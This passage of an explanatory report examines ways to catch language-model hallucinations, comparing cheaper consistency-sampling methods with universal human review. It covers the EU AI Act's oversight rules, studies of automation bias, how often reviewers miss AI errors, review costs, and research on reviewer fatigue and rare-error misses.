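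An operator who uses ReASC to detect hallucinations has to be careful with the answers it accepts without further sampling. On GSM8K with Llama 3.2 3B, nearly 9% of these were wrong in the version that uses labeled data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that systematic overconfidence could undermine the method. Skipping the extra samples may still lose little, because Huang and colleagues found that agreement between samples hardly separates right from wrong among highly confident answers. The operator could use the money saved to check these answers with a second model or an outside source, provided nobody treats them as already checked. ReASC requires the full distribution over tokens, so it mainly suits people who host their own model.

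### Reusing shared computation

Samples for the same question often begin with the same words. If two answers both start "The capital of Brazil is", the model computes the same probabilities for the next word each time. The Decoding Memory Pipeline, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Decoding Memories*, stores the probabilities from the first answer and uses them to draw the next word of the second without running the model again. Once a new answer differs from every stored one, the model computes the rest as usual.

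This step doesn't change the distribution of the samples, so it poses no risk to detection. The pipeline adds two shortcuts that do change it. If the most likely stored word has a probability above 0.8, the pipeline repeats that word instead of drawing at random. It also makes words that seem to carry little new information more predictable, so that more answers share the same wording.

Gao and colleagues tested the pipeline on hallucination detection with two 7-billion-parameter models, four sets of questions and seven detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The pipeline made generation 1.9 to 2.8 times faster. The abstract's "up to 3x" matches the theoretical limit for the best case, in which the pipeline skipped 66.8% of the model's steps (1/(1 − 0.668) ≈ 3).

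Averaged over the detectors, the AUROC never fell by more than half a point, but individual results varied more. Gao and colleagues report a largest drop of 2.9%, but in their own results SelfCheckGPT fell from 65.1 to 60.1 on one dataset with Mistral 7B. In a separate test on trivia questions with Llama 2 7B, the exact step alone skipped 57% of the computation and left the average AUROC unchanged at about 70. An operator who wants unaltered samples can therefore use only that step and keep most of the saving.

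The pipeline needs extra memory and control over how the model runs. It probably helps less with long answers such as biographies, because two samples may differ from the first sentence on. Users of commercial interfaces can reuse only the prompt, through caching.

### Predicting which questions need samples

The methods so far draw at least one answer before determining whether to draw more. Yoon and colleagues instead predict a question's difficulty from the model's internal states as it processes the question. Their method, ACTSC, uses a simple probe trained on math problems that people had rated very easy or very hard. Setup took under three minutes for Qwen2.5 7B. If the predicted difficulty is below the dataset's average, the model answers once. Otherwise, it draws samples in groups of up to five until one answer has more than half the votes.

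On MATH-500 with Gemma 3 4B, ACTSC averaged 5.2 samples instead of 40, a reduction of 87%, and accuracy rose from 67.6% to 70.0%. The comparison favors ACTSC in two ways. Forty samples is a very high baseline, and an average of 5.2 would not reduce sampling for an operator who already draws five. ACTSC also stops at a simple majority, while Yoon and colleagues required 95% agreement from adaptive consistency, so some of the reduction comes from the looser rule rather than the probe. Accuracy on the AIME is not informative, because each year's contest has only 30 problems and most differences amounted to a single problem.

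It is also unclear whether difficulty in this sense predicts hallucination. A question about a stranger's birthday is not hard in the way a math problem is, and a question that invites a popular misconception may look easy. ACTSC reduced sampling on expert-level science questions from 40 samples to 8.7, but Yoon and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answers, not how many errors disagreement between samples would have revealed. An operator with access to internal states and labeled answers would do better to train a probe that predicts errors directly, as SAPLMA does.

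### Training a model to check itself

A model can also learn to do a consistency check while it writes. In *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), the model learns from worked examples with five steps:

1. It answers the question.
2. It writes a related question that tests the answer, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. It answers the related question.
4. It answers the original question again.
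5. It judges whether its two answers to the original question agree, then gives the answer if they do and declines if they don't.

Some of these examples contain false answers, because the model has to learn what to do after a mistake. The method, called VeriFY, leaves those answers out of the training loss, so the model reads them as context but isn't trained to write them.

Altinisik and colleagues trained eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on trivia questions. The table shows the share of all test questions that three of these models answered correctly and incorrectly; they declined to answer the rest. VeriFY here is the version that leaves out of the loss everything up to the last false answer. The sampling method declines to answer when several separate samples disagree.

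| Model | Untrained: right / wrong | Sampling: right / wrong | VeriFY: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 74.0% / 11.3% | 74.7% / 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% / 23.1% | 72.8% / 13.7% | 70.9% / 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 58.4% / 2.1% | 75.8% / 9.7% |

VeriFY removed about half of Gemma 2 9B's errors and few of its right answers, without drawing separate samples. Sampling was far stricter on Llama 3.1 8B, removing most of the errors but also more than a quarter of the right answers. Which is better depends on how serious an error is. A looser threshold might have made sampling less strict. Altinisik and colleagues also found that small Qwen and Llama models were often bad at judging whether samples agreed, so a stronger comparison model might have improved the sampling results.

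According to the abstract, VeriFY reduced hallucination rates by between 9.7% and 53.3%. The trivia results imply larger reductions, of 32% to 76%, for the two versions that leave false answers out of the loss, but VeriFY was trained on questions from the same collection. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere. Of the HotpotQA questions that Gemma 2 9B answered rather than declined, it got 56.0% right with one version of VeriFY, 55.9% with sampling and 44.2% with neither.

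VeriFY replaces several requests with one, but the operator still pays for the extra steps the model writes. These steps are also less independent than separate samples. During training, the model answered the related question without seeing its first answer, but in use it writes both in the same text, so an early mistake can influence the later answer. So far, the evidence covers only questions with a single short answer, and only people who can train the model can use the method.

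## Having a person review every output

Cheaper samples don't help catch the 200 errors a day that the model in the example deployment repeats in every sample. A person who knows the subject might catch them. Under universal review, someone reads every output before anyone uses it. In theory, this is the most complete safeguard available without outside sources, but it is expensive, and reviewers miss more errors than most people would expect.

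### The case for reading everything

A knowledgeable reader has information that the model lacks or fails to use. A doctor who knows the risks of tetracycline in pregnancy would notice the problem with the drug that Llama 3 8B chose every time in the Lyme disease question. If a doctor reviewed every output, they would see this answer, which repeated sampling would not flag because it was always the same.

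A reviewer can also notice when an answer leaves something out, such as a warning, which a consistency check would miss because it scores only the sentences in the answer. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. It reports hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. It also notes that omissions may be harder for a reviewer to spot, because nothing on the page is wrong.

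Another argument for human review is that it gives a harmed customer a named person to hold to account, just as a doctor who signs a letter answers for what it says. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that when software contributes to a decision, responsibility spreads across the developer, the organization that deploys the system and the person who uses it. Holding the reviewer to account is fair only if they have enough time and knowledge to find the errors.

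Review also produces labels, since reviewers mark answers as right or wrong. The operator can use these labels to estimate the error rate, choose a threshold for a detector or train a probe. Reviewers' mistakes carry over into the labels, so an operator who doesn't correct for them will underestimate the error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for grading students, screening job applicants and pricing life or health insurance. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

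- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The article doesn't require a person to read every output. It comes closest in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 adds that organizations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

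These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary customer service chatbot would usually fall outside both groups.

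Professional rules can be stricter than the Act. O'Kane and colleagues note that health care regulators and professional bodies require clear, concise and contemporaneous records, and they describe note-taking systems that produce drafts for a clinician to review and approve. A dentist who uses such a system therefore has to read every note, whatever Article 14 requires.

### How much two rounds of review removed

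The most impressive figure in favor of review comes from a study of dictated medical notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians at two American health systems. Speech recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

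| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% when discussing how clinicians review AI drafts. But the transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians then removed about half of the rest. Transcriptionists are trained to find such errors, and they could check the text against the original recording. Their part of the result is therefore evidence for comparing a text with its source, which is an external evidence check done by a person.

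The physicians' part is closer to ordinary review, and some of it was careless. Transcriptionists leave a marked blank where they can't make out a word, and the physician is supposed to fill it in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three notes the missing word was clinically significant.

The study also predates drafting by language models, which make different mistakes from speech recognition software. Many speech recognition errors are obvious nonsense, such as "neck veins are evaluated" where the physician had said "follow up in 3 to 5 d". Others read normally. When one physician prescribed oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed), the software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, since the shorter instruction looks like a normal prescription. A language model's errors are usually more like the missing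 "PRN" than the obvious nonsense.

### What reviewers miss in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit replies that a language model had drafted to 18 patient messages. Four replies contained serious errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed the error.

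*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, from the PcMED Project, reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. They missed about two thirds of the errors, so they must have edited roughly a fifth to a third of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. An operator who treats edits as proof of careful reading would therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers catch.

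This was a small simulation in one region. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from the results how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The four errors also weren't all hallucinations in the strict sense, since the two most dangerous replies failed mainly by leaving out an urgent warning.

Code reviewers did about as badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the other two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could reread the requirements, inspect the code and run their own tests, so they had what they needed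 to find the defects.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have helped an operator find the bad reviews.

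Time was a better clue, with participants spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is probably time spent repairing the code after finding the problem, so the figures do not show that slower reading alone would double the catch rate. But the people who caught defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking.

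The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first solutions, which may have made them more careful, though practice could have had the same effect. A visible defect also seemed to make participants more attentive for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With only 11 cases, the second figure is very uncertain.

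### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. It can make people follow bad advice, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug because the software suggested it. It can also make them overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, as may have happened with the child's ketoacidosis.

A physician who misses an error may have been in a hurry or may not have known the current vaccination guidance, so the miss alone doesn't prove automation bias. To isolate the effect of automation bias, researchers must change only the machine's part in the task.

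*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, each already labeled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal too lenient. Half of the teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

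When the proposal was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 if they believed it came from an AI. The difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. The published figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the teachers and gives an effect of 0.30 points. When the proposal was too lenient, where the teachers believed it came from made no significant difference.

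The AI label therefore had a fairly small effect, and in one direction only. Most of the error remained without it. The proposed mark was three points off, and teachers who thought it came from a colleague still ended up nearly 1.5 points from the fair mark, although they could have found the right answer by counting. People tend to stay close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Replacing the AI's draft with a human's would not remove this effect, but asking reviewers to form their own view before seeing the draft might.

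Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability. That explanation is doubtful, because they also report that teachers in both scenarios rated human graders as more able than the AI.

Radiologists have shown a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to classify mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These figures do not compare reading with AI to reading without it. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, cites this experiment as a warning that automation bias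 can weaken oversight even by the most experienced readers.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated 63% of the images as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the result doesn't prove that experts are unaffected by the AI's errors, and the mammography results suggest that they are affected. Sánchez, who reviewed the medical evidence as a whole, concludes that reliance on AI can impair performance but that the size and duration of the effect remain unknown.

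The design of the review task can also affect how often people correct the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to accept or reject it. A randomly chosen half also had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure.

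Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, a result emphasized in the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, also called *Bias in the Loop*. But those who typed rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%. So the extra work made people less willing to object but didn't make them less accurate overall. If a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction, an operator should still make it easy to flag an answer and leave the correction for later.

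An accuracy of 68% is unimpressive on this test. Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value, so someone who rejected every value would have been right 57% of the time. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve the results. Attitudes had more influence. People skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values.

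### When nothing looks wrong

Automation bias can explain a missed error only if the reader could have noticed some sign of it, and often there is none. Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1935, when it opened in 1932. The sentence is grammatical and the date is believable. Even a careful, rested and suspicious reader who doesn't know the bridge and has no source to consult can only guess whether the date is right.

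In Beck and colleagues' experiment, how often participants caught an error depended on its type. They caught 82% of the misspelled or invented values, which they could find by comparing the suggestion with the table, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though a summary of those rules appeared on every screen. In one table, the suggested value was correct, but only 21% of the participants accepted it, because recognizing that it was correct required knowledge of two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity.

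Expertise made a similar difference in the coding study. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is plausible. Frequent use of AI agents had no measurable relation to the catch rate. An operator should therefore choose reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with AI.

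Even experts share some of a model's mistakes. A reviewer who learned the popular story about Rosa Parks at school will approve it when a model repeats it. Reviewers will probably catch fewer popular misconceptions than other repeated errors. This weakens the best argument for universal review, but much less in specialized fields, where a trained reader knows many things that the general public gets wrong.

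A reviewer's access to sources matters as much as their knowledge. Someone reviewing a summary with the original document open can find unsupported claims without being an expert, and a support agent with the customer's file can check an account balance. Without a source, a reviewer can catch only errors that contradict something they already know or another part of the answer.

### What universal review costs

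In the example deployment, a reviewer spends two minutes on each answer at $40 an hour. For 10,000 answers a day, that means

10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 hours,

or about 48 reviewers who each read for seven hours, at a cost of $13,333 a day. If answers arrive every day of the week and each reviewer works five days, the operator needs about 67 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Users also wait at least two minutes for every answer, which rules out most live chat.

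Two minutes is little time to review an answer. An answer of 300 tokens has about 225 words and takes about a minute to read, which leaves six seconds to judge each of its ten sentences. Clinicians in the simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent about 48 seconds per table on the scored items, and each table involved only one figure. At that pace, checking one claim in each of ten sentences would take eight minutes.

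| Time per answer | Hours a day | Reviewers | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (the assumption) | 333 | 48 | $13,333 |
| 4.5 minutes (editing a clinical note) | 750 | 108 | $30,000 |
| 8 minutes (ten claims at 48 seconds) | 1,333 | 191 | $53,333 |

Unchecked errors cost the operator $25,000 a day. Reviewing every answer for two minutes costs $1.33 per answer, so it saves money only if reviewers catch more than 53% of the errors. If they catch a third, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, they prevent $8,333 in daily losses, but the operator is $5,000 a day worse off after paying for the review. If they catch 88%, which matches the fall from 138 to 17 faulty notes in Zhou and colleagues' study, the operator saves about $8,600 a day. But that result took two rounds of review, including one by trained specialists with access to the recording, and would cost more than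 $1.33 per answer.

At 4.5 minutes per answer, review costs more than all the errors together, so it would not be worth the expense even if reviewers caught every error. But if the average error cost $500 instead of $50, catching a third of the errors would save $83,333 a day, more than any of the costs in the table. Reviewing every output is therefore easiest to justify where a single mistake can injure someone or cost a great deal of money.

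Reviewers can also introduce errors, as the participants who rejected a correct emissions figure did. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of the 9,500 right answers a day, they would add 95 errors, more than half the number they would remove by catching a third of the 500 wrong answers.

Reviewing every output is easier to justify when the reviewer would otherwise have written the text. A physician has to answer a patient's message anyway, so review adds only the difference between the time needed to edit a draft and the time needed to write a reply. However, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study based on 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, which found that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing from scratch.

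People also read some drafts that are useless to them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 health professionals in New York City used AI-drafted replies to patient messages over about ten months. The professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, and these unneeded drafts added to the reading. An operator can avoid this by generating drafts only when someone intends to answer.

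A reviewer in the example deployment who spends two minutes on each answer reads 210 in a working day, of which ten or eleven contain an error. The low catch rates in the experiments above come from people who did much less reviewing. Biro and colleagues' physicians reviewed 18 drafts, Beck and colleagues' participants judged ten tables, and each Greek teacher gave a single mark. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians' attention may have declined because most drafts were sound, but such a short session cannot show how people perform after hours of reading. Goulas and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out time pressure and fatigue.

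## Reviewer fatigue: what is established and what can be done

A reviewer in the example deployment who catches a third of the errors objects to three or four answers a day and approves more than 200. Anyone would expect that person to tire and miss more as the day goes on. But people use the word "fatigue" for four different effects:

- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task goes on.
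- The rare-error effect is the rise in misses when errors are rare. It can affect a reviewer who has just started work.
- Haste is what happens when the volume of work leaves too little time for each item.
- Decision fatigue is a supposed drift toward the easiest choice after many decisions. For a reviewer, the easiest choice is usually to approve.

The evidence is strongest for the rare-error effect and weakest for decision fatigue. An operator needs to know which one is affecting reviewers, because a break may help a tired reviewer but doesn't change how rare errors are.

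### Decline with time on task

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, about one per second. About a dozen times per half hour, the pointer made a double jump, which they had to report. Their detection fell by roughly 10% to 15% after the first half hour. The Royal Air Force shortened its operators' shifts as a result.

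A day of real work can have a similar but smaller effect. Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures in bone images, once before a day of clinical reading and once after it. Their average AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

The largest field test found no benefit from having two reviewers read the same cases in opposite orders. In the English breast screening program, two people read each mammogram, usually in batches of a few dozen. If both become less accurate toward the end of a batch and read it in the same order, they will tend to miss the same cancers, so reversing the order for one of them should catch more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomized trial of nearly 1.2 million women, in which the second reader read half of the batches in reverse order. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the reversed batches and 0.87% in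 the others, a difference well within chance.

A 2024 follow-up directly measured how the same program's 360 readers performed as they worked through a batch. They became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. This shows that professionals can watch for rare signals for half an hour without getting worse at it. But these readers were experts working in fairly short batches, so the result doesn't rule out a decline over seven hours of continuous reading.

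### More misses when errors are rare

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) examined whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Volunteers searched artificial images of baggage for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, so volunteers could have looked for longer.

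In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody seems to have noticed the change. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

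Readers had fewer misses in the laboratory even though the session lasted about three hours. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so radiologists could see these cancers when looking for them in a set where cancer was common.

Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, since clinical work also has interruptions and deadlines. Signal detection theory helps to separate the possible causes. It describes a reader by two numbers. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reader can tell faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the reader wants before objecting. If H is the share of faulty items that the reader flags, F is the share of sound items flagged by mistake, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, then

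d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

In the laboratory, the radiologists had H = 0.88 and F = 0.27, so d′ = 1.79 and c = −0.28. In the clinic, they had H = 0.70 and F = 0.20, so d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. They were more reluctant to flag a case in the clinic, as the rare-error effect predicts, but they also seem to have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart. The change in criterion alone would have raised misses from 12% to about 23%. Something else, perhaps clinical pressure or chance in a sample of 50 cancers, may account for the rest of the rise to 30%.

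*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while sensitivity hardly changed. Expertise made no reliable difference, so choosing experienced reviewers doesn't solve this problem, although they will recognize more of the errors they look at properly.

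The size of the average shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could not obtain data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

Feedback after every item made the shift larger. A searcher who hears "correct, nothing there" dozens of times in a row learns that targets are rare. Reviewers of model output seldom learn immediately whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the shift in their case.

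It is also somewhat uncertain why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued in 2007 that many misses are slips of the hand by people who have gotten used to pressing "no". In their experiment, the higher miss rate for rare targets disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead blame wandering attention, after testing 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of the displays. An operator can guard against slips with little effort by adding an undo button and holding each approved answer for a few seconds before sending it.

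One type of error can be very rare even when errors overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of a chatbot may likewise become good at spotting its usual wrong dates but still miss the one answer in a thousand that omits a drug warning.

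### Haste under volume

Reading faster can cause misses even when the reader isn't tired. In a small pilot, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The share of scans with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27%.

The best long-term record of how rising volume affects review comes from software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

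| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled and accounted for almost all of the additional work.

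The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it would probably have risen if reviewers were letting more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that went unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

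This result counts against the idea that less thorough human review quickly leads to disaster, but it doesn't show that reviewers caught as many errors as before. A reversal happens only after someone notices a problem, so a defect that a hurried reviewer missed and nobody has since noticed would not appear in the figures. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Automated reviewers and better models may also have made up for the lost human attention. The study didn't measure what share of errors reviewers caught, for example by planting known errors in the code, so it can't separate these explanations.

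It also doesn't show that the reviewers were tired. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The reviewers seem to have looked at some AI-written changes quite closely and let many others through. Rationing attention this way can be sensible if people choose the right changes to read.

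The company also had a safety net that many operators lack. A chatbot's answer can't be reversed once a customer has acted on it, and an automated reviewer of prose can't run tests as a reviewer of code can.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-written and other changes. The paper presents this as a sign of reduced attention, but the ratio would also fall if AI tools wrote more lines for the same task. The review rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. The gap may therefore reflect who submits the code rather than how reviewers treat AI-written changes.

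*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time reviewing them, and their bug counts rose by 9%. If the bug and pull request figures cover the same work, there were about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, so the higher bug count does not by itself show that quality suffered.

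### Worse decisions late in a session

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65% of the time. That share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after a meal break, a pattern newspapers called the "hungry judges" effect.

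However, the order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually came last in a session. Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favorable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly quick refusals at the end. His simulations showed that this habit could produce much of the decline without any fatigue. A fall from 65% to zero is also implausibly large for a psychological effect, because if hunger affected judgment that much, people would notice it in other work, such as surgery.

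Evidence from medicine is mixed. Linder and colleagues (2014) looked at nearly 22,000 visits to primary care clinics for respiratory infections. The odds that a clinician prescribed an antibiotic were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first, which suggests that tired clinicians choose the easier option. But patients seen later in a session may differ from those seen earlier, and clinicians who are running late have a reason to finish quickly even if they are not tired.

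Andersson and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test, using decisions by nurses on Sweden's national medical advice line. Callers reach the nurses in nearly random order, and the researchers registered their predictions before the analysis. They found no credible evidence of decision fatigue, so an operator should not design a review schedule around it. Regular breaks may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as reviewers' comfort.

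### How far the results carry over to text

The studies of X-ray images are a better guide to reviewing a model's answers than Mackworth's clock is. The clock's double jump was over in a moment, so a volunteer whose attention lapsed for a second had no second chance to see it. A model's answer stays in view, and its reviewer can reread a sentence. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between older vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on.

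The rare-error effect probably carries over best, because it concerns willingness to object rather than eyesight. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed, 2% to 5% of the displays had targets, and 5% of the answers in the example deployment have errors. If the operator switched to a better model with errors in 0.5% of its answers, fewer errors would reach the reviewers, but the reviewers would probably miss a larger share.

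The comparison with radiology doesn't hold for errors such as a believable wrong date. A radiologist who looks straight at a tumor can usually recognize it, but a reviewer who doesn't know the correct date can't see that a believable one is wrong. Rest therefore won't prevent some of the misses that operators attribute to fatigue, because the reviewers didn't know enough to catch the error.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue more broadly that overseeing AI weakens the skills needed to oversee it, because people who check automated work all day stop practicing the task itself and become less able to notice when it goes wrong. Their position paper draws on studies of automation and on reports from programmers who find checking AI code mind-numbing, but it does not test reviewers over time. This loss of skill is plausible for someone who joins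 a company as a reviewer and never does the underlying work. It is less of a worry for a physician who edits a few AI drafts between patients.

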